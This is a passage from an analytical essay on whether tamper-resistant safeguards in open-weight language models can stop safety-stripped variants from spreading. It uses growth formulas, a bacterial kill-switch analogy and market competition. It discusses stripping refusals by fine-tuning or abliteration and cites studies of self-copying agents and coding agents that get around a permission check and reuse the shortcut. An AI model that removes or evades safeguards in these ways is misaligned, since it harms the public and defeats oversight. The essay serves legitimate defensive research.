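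Developers can also lower v directly. Many people who look for an uncensored model are probably annoyed by refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refuses fewer of them gives these people less reason to switch. In the growth model, lowering v by 0.05 has the same effect as five more points of damage to stripped variants. Some defenses raise v instead. In Feng and colleagues' tests, SEAM made a model refuse many more harmless questions, which would give ordinary users a reason to want a stripped variant.

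### What a higher cost of removal achieves

Anchoring defenses aim to make stripping expensive, and they don't necessarily make the stripped model worse. A higher cost means that fewer people produce stripped variants, so these start with a smaller share of use. It doesn't change how fast that share grows. If the net advantage is s a month and the starting share is x, stripped variants reach half of all use after

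ln((1 − x) / x) / s months.

With a net advantage of 0.1, stripped variants that start with a share of 1 in 10,000 take about 92 months to reach half. If the developer makes them a hundred times rarer at the start, at 1 in 1,000,000, they take about 138 months, a delay of 46 months. Another hundredfold cut would add another 46 months, but if the net advantage were 0.2, each cut would add only 23.

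These are long times for an AI model. If people use a lineage for two years before moving on, stripped variants that start at 1 in 10,000 of its use reach only about 0.1%, so delaying their spread could be enough for the developer. But stripped variants of the next lineage may start with a larger share, because people who learned to strip the old model keep their tools and their audience. This may be why Gemma 4 lost its refusals so soon after release.

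Making removal harder has a more lasting effect if coupling already puts stripped variants at a disadvantage. Stripped variants then keep dying out, but people keep making new ones. Suppose that each month a fraction m of the use of intact variants switches to newly stripped ones, and that stripped variants lose use relative to intact ones at a rate of d a month. The stripped share settles at m / d. With m at 0.001 and d at 0.1, that is 1%. Making removal ten times rarer lowers it to 0.1% permanently. An anchoring defense and a self-destruction defense could therefore be more effective together than either is alone, which gives some support to designs like SEAM that include both.

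A share can stay constant while the number it represents grows. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves a result of this kind for AI agents that copy themselves. Even if unauthorized copies each leave fewer than one successor on average, so that every line of them dies out, their expected number can grow without limit if an expanding authorized population keeps producing more. In the example above, when a lineage has a hundred times as many users, 1% of its use is a hundred times as large.

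### One successful removal is enough

Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards, because nobody can reliably stop others from sharing the result, as Casper and colleagues point out. If removal costs $100,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 per person, and the people who publish stripped models usually charge nothing. Once a good stripped variant is public, the cost of making it no longer affects how fast it spreads, although the calculation of delay relies on that cost to keep stripped variants rare.

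Lost ability is different, because every copy of a damaged model has the same damage. The main theoretical advantage of coupling over anchoring is that users of a stripped variant bear c for as long as they use it.

The advantage lasts until someone produces a stripped variant with little damage, which others can then copy just as freely. The spread of stripped variants therefore depends on the smallest loss anyone has achieved. If the average attacker loses 20 points by stripping the safeguards and the best attacker loses two, c is two as soon as the best attacker publishes.

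That attacker doesn't have to start from the developer's release either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that the gap between the model evaluators tested and the models people use widens with each generation of derivatives. If harmless fine-tuning weakens coupling even occasionally, a large lineage will contain some derivatives with weak coupling, and an attacker can look for those. Distillation may be another way to avoid the coupling, since a new student model would probably learn the abilities without it.

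### Engineered microbes as an analogy

Synthetic biologists face a similar problem in bacteria, and they have measured how long their solutions last. An engineered gene usually slows a cell's growth. When a mutation disables the gene, the mutant grows faster than cells in which the gene still works, and its descendants take over the population. In the growth model, this is the case where v is positive and c is zero.

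One remedy is to overlap the engineered gene with one the cell needs. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so the same stretch can encode two proteins when read from different starting points. The sequence ABCDEFG gives ABC and DEF when read from the first letter, but BCD and EFG when read from the second. A mutation that disables the engineered gene will then often disable the essential one too. The mutant dies or grows poorly, which raises c.

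In 2019 Blazejewski, Ho and Wang of Columbia University published CAMEOS, an algorithm for designing such overlaps. It has to change both genes to fit them into one sequence, and it predicts which changes the proteins will tolerate using a database of hundreds of thousands of natural sequences (CUIMC, *New Designer Proteins Come with Built-In Safeguards*). In one example in *E. coli*, overlapping a gene with an essential one severely restricted the mutations that the shared stretch could carry. But Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues noted in *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* (2023) that whether such overlaps could keep engineered circuits stable was still untested.

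Chlebek and colleagues tested this with a toxin gene, which cells gain a strong advantage by losing. The gene is part of a kill switch, a circuit for destroying engineered bacteria on command. The team inserted it inside a gene that a soil bacterium needs to make isoleucine, an essential nutrient. Ten populations grew without isoleucine and so depended on the outer gene, while ten others were given isoleucine. The researchers then tracked the share of cells that could survive the toxin.

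| Toxin gene | Isoleucine supplied? | Generations until 10% of cells escaped |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Yes | About 37 on average |
| Overlapped | Yes | About 22 on average |
| Overlapped | No | At most about 113 in seven populations; not reached by 132 in the other three |

So the overlap protected the toxin gene for several times as long, but only while the cells needed the other gene. Once the food contained isoleucine, the overlap gave no protection. People who use stripped models can likewise send ordinary work to an undamaged model and use the stripped one only for requests that the undamaged model refuses. A loss of general ability therefore matters little to them unless it also affects those requests.

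In three of the ten populations without isoleucine, sampled cells had deleted the toxin gene completely. The overlap didn't prevent this because the toxin gene was in the last part of the outer gene, which this bacterium turned out not to need for making isoleucine. Chlebek and colleagues had tied the toxin to something that only looked essential. A defense that ties refusals to exam scores could have the same flaw if the exams measure abilities that the attacker doesn't need.

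Sampled cells from the other seven populations still had a working toxin gene. Most had mutations in the genes that control it, which probably made the cells produce less toxin in normal conditions. With a lighter burden, they had less to gain from losing the gene. This corresponds to lowering v and seems to have helped keep the kill switch working.

Population size matters too. Decrulle, Frénoy and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering gene overlaps to sustain genetic constructs in vivo*, overlapped 41% of a costly gene with one for antibiotic resistance. In ordinary *E. coli*, this blocked 24% of the mutations that would otherwise have let cells escape. In a strain prone to mutations that shift the reading frame, it blocked 72%. They calculate the median time until the first escaping mutant as

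ln 2 / (μ × N) generations

where μ is the rate of escaping mutations per cell and N is the number of cells. For the second strain, they predict that the overlap makes this time four to five times longer. But doubling the population halves it, and they warn that some escaping mutants "will eventually arise and invade".

The same formula applies to attempts to strip a model's safeguards without damaging the model, assuming that attempts succeed independently. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the median time to the first success is 69 months at 100 attempts a month and seven months at 1,000. Popular models attract more attempts, so coupling would probably fail soonest on the models where it would matter most.

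Foo, Uruthirapathy and colleagues (2025) report the best result for microbes in *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut*. They built an enzyme that destroys engineered DNA when bacteria leave the body and cool down, and overlapped its gene with the gene for an antidote to a poison the same cells make. A cell that lost the enzyme would usually lose the antidote too. The escape rate fell from about 1 in 100,000 to less than 1 in 10 billion, and the system worked for over a week in the guts of mice.

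Foo and colleagues reached that rate by fixing one failure after another. In an early version, most escapes came from a mobile piece of DNA that inserted itself into the enzyme's gene, and 59 of 75 such insertions were in the part with no overlap. After the researchers changed a vulnerable sequence, 28 of 30 insertions hit the site the enzyme was supposed to cut. Blocking one escape route made another the most common, much as attackers who can't fine-tune a model may turn to abliteration. The researchers could keep redesigning the bacteria, but a developer can't redesign weights that people have already downloaded.

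The link doesn't require the two genes to work together. *Synthetic overlapping genes stabilize genetic systems* (2026) describes a method for inserting one gene into a flexible region of another. The inner gene contributes nothing to the outer gene's function, yet selection for the outer gene changed which disabling mutations the inner one could acquire. This is mildly encouraging for coupling, because a safeguard such as refusing to help with a crime also has little to do with a capability such as solving equations.

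The analogy makes coupling look more effective than it would be for AI models, in several ways. Unlike random mutations, attackers can read the paper that describes a defense and plan around it. A model that has lost ten points on an exam is still useful for many purposes, whereas a bacterium without an essential gene dies. People can also copy a stripped model to thousands of computers in a day, while an escaped bacterium has to outgrow its neighbors over many generations. One difference favors the developer, though. Decrulle and colleagues' cultures had about four billion cells per milliliter, far more than the number of people who will ever try to strip a language model.

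### Competition from uncoupled lineages

Users can also switch to another developer's model, which the analysis so far has left out, and a defense that makes a model less capable gives them a reason to. Let u be the ability that the model loses when the developer adds the defense. The table uses b and v from the earlier example, with u at 3 points and c at 20. It compares growth with that of an intact model from a lineage that lacks the defense but is otherwise equal.

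| Variant | Formula | Relative monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled, intact | −b × u | −0.03 |
| Coupled, stripped | v − b × (u + c) | −0.13 |
| Uncoupled, intact | 0 | 0 |
| Uncoupled, stripped | v | +0.10 |

The stripped coupled variant grows more slowly than the intact coupled one, as intended. But both grow more slowly than their uncoupled counterparts, and the uncoupled stripped variant grows fastest. If the two intact variants start with equal use, the coupled one's share of their combined use falls to about a third within two years. If coupling reduced utility by 12.6 points, as much as TAR's biosecurity version lost on MMLU, that share would fall to about 5%.

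Selection therefore also affects whether developers adopt the defense. Developers who add a defense that makes their models less useful lose users to developers who don't, so the average safety of the population can fall even though each coupled lineage gets safer. A defense that didn't reduce usefulness would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't stop variants stripped of their safeguards from spreading in other lineages.

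Uncoupled rivals also limit how much capability coupling can take away from an attacker. Suppose a coupled model scores 70 on some exam and would score 50 after stripping, while an uncoupled rival scores 65, or 64 after stripping. The attacker uses the rival and gets 64. If the stronger model had not been coupled, the attacker might have gotten 69. Coupling therefore lowers the attacker's score by only 5 points, even though stripping the coupled model would lower its score by 20. In general, coupling can protect only the lead that the coupled model has over the best uncoupled alternative. It would do the most good on the most capable open-weight model, and only until an uncoupled model catches up.

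Pressure from outside the market could change these results. For instance, a hosting platform could recommend only coupled models, or a government could require coupling in the models it buys. In the table, such support would have to add more than 0.03 a month for the intact coupled model to keep up with its intact rival, and more than 0.13 for it to keep up with the stripped rival. A rule that covered all major developers would remove the competitive disadvantage. There are few such developers, but they work in several countries, and one that refused could supply everyone else with uncoupled models.

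### Changes that tests of single models miss

A safety test examines one model, so it does not measure how selection changes the mix of models in use. In Sokhansanj's tests, the compliance rate was 80.0% for modified models and 19.2% for unmodified ones. At those rates, the average across all use would be 20.4% if modified models got 2% of use and 31.4% if they got 20%, even though no model had changed. Cadotte proves that selection among self-copying agents can similarly push a population's average rate of unauthorized reproduction above a certified limit while each agent's rate stays fixed.

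*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that competition can likewise eliminate safety-oriented variants from a population of self-improving AI systems, and that standard evaluations of individual agents cannot reveal this. In the paper's example, systems adjust the connections between agents to improve performance, which creates an incentive to cut back on safety checks.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) illustrates the role of inheritance with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill and scores highly for its work, and a later model trained on that work may learn the shortcut too. The paper proposes adding security checks to the step that decides which updates to keep. Public derivatives don't pass through a single step like this, though a platform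 that tested models before recommending them would do something similar.

These accounts mostly concern agents that copy or modify themselves, whereas people make and choose today's derivatives. They can show what could happen, but they don't establish how strong selection on public models is. Cadotte notes that evidence of Darwinian evolution among deployed agents would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. The same standard makes sense for derivatives. Showing that stripped models have an advantage would require comparing the number of compressed copies people make of them with the number made of intact models of similar quality and age.

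A researcher could estimate the advantage by pairing stripped variants with their intact parents and comparing how fast their downloads grow. For ordinary models, which probably lose little ability when stripped, the difference in growth rates would be about v. The estimate would be rough, because downloads are a poor measure of use and stripped variants get less publicity than official releases. It would still be better than the guesses used here, and it would give developers some idea of how large a loss of ability coupling has to cause.

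### Where coupling could still help

The case for coupling is strongest for casual users. Most people install whatever a popular program offers rather than searching for the best stripped variant, and they may pick an uncensored model because it seems to have no disadvantages. If it were noticeably worse at coding or arithmetic, many of them would probably choose the ordinary version. Their v is small, so even a modest c could be enough. This also makes coupling more promising against harms that grow with the number of users, such as harassment or dangerous advice to people in a crisis. Halving the use of stripped variants might prevent about half of that harm.

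Coupling is much less promising where one user can cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has a very large v and will put up with a damaged model or look for an undamaged one. For this kind of harm, the share of use that goes to stripped variants hardly matters compared with whether any variant will comply and is capable enough to help. Such a variant can still exist even as the average safety of the lineage rises.

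Even then, a delay may be worthwhile if others use the time well. If coupling on the leading open-weight model delayed equally capable stripped variants by six months, software companies could fix security flaws and laboratories could improve their screening of DNA orders in the meantime. The benefit depends on how much they can do in that time and whether they know it is limited. They would have less reason to hurry if the developer described the safeguard as permanent.
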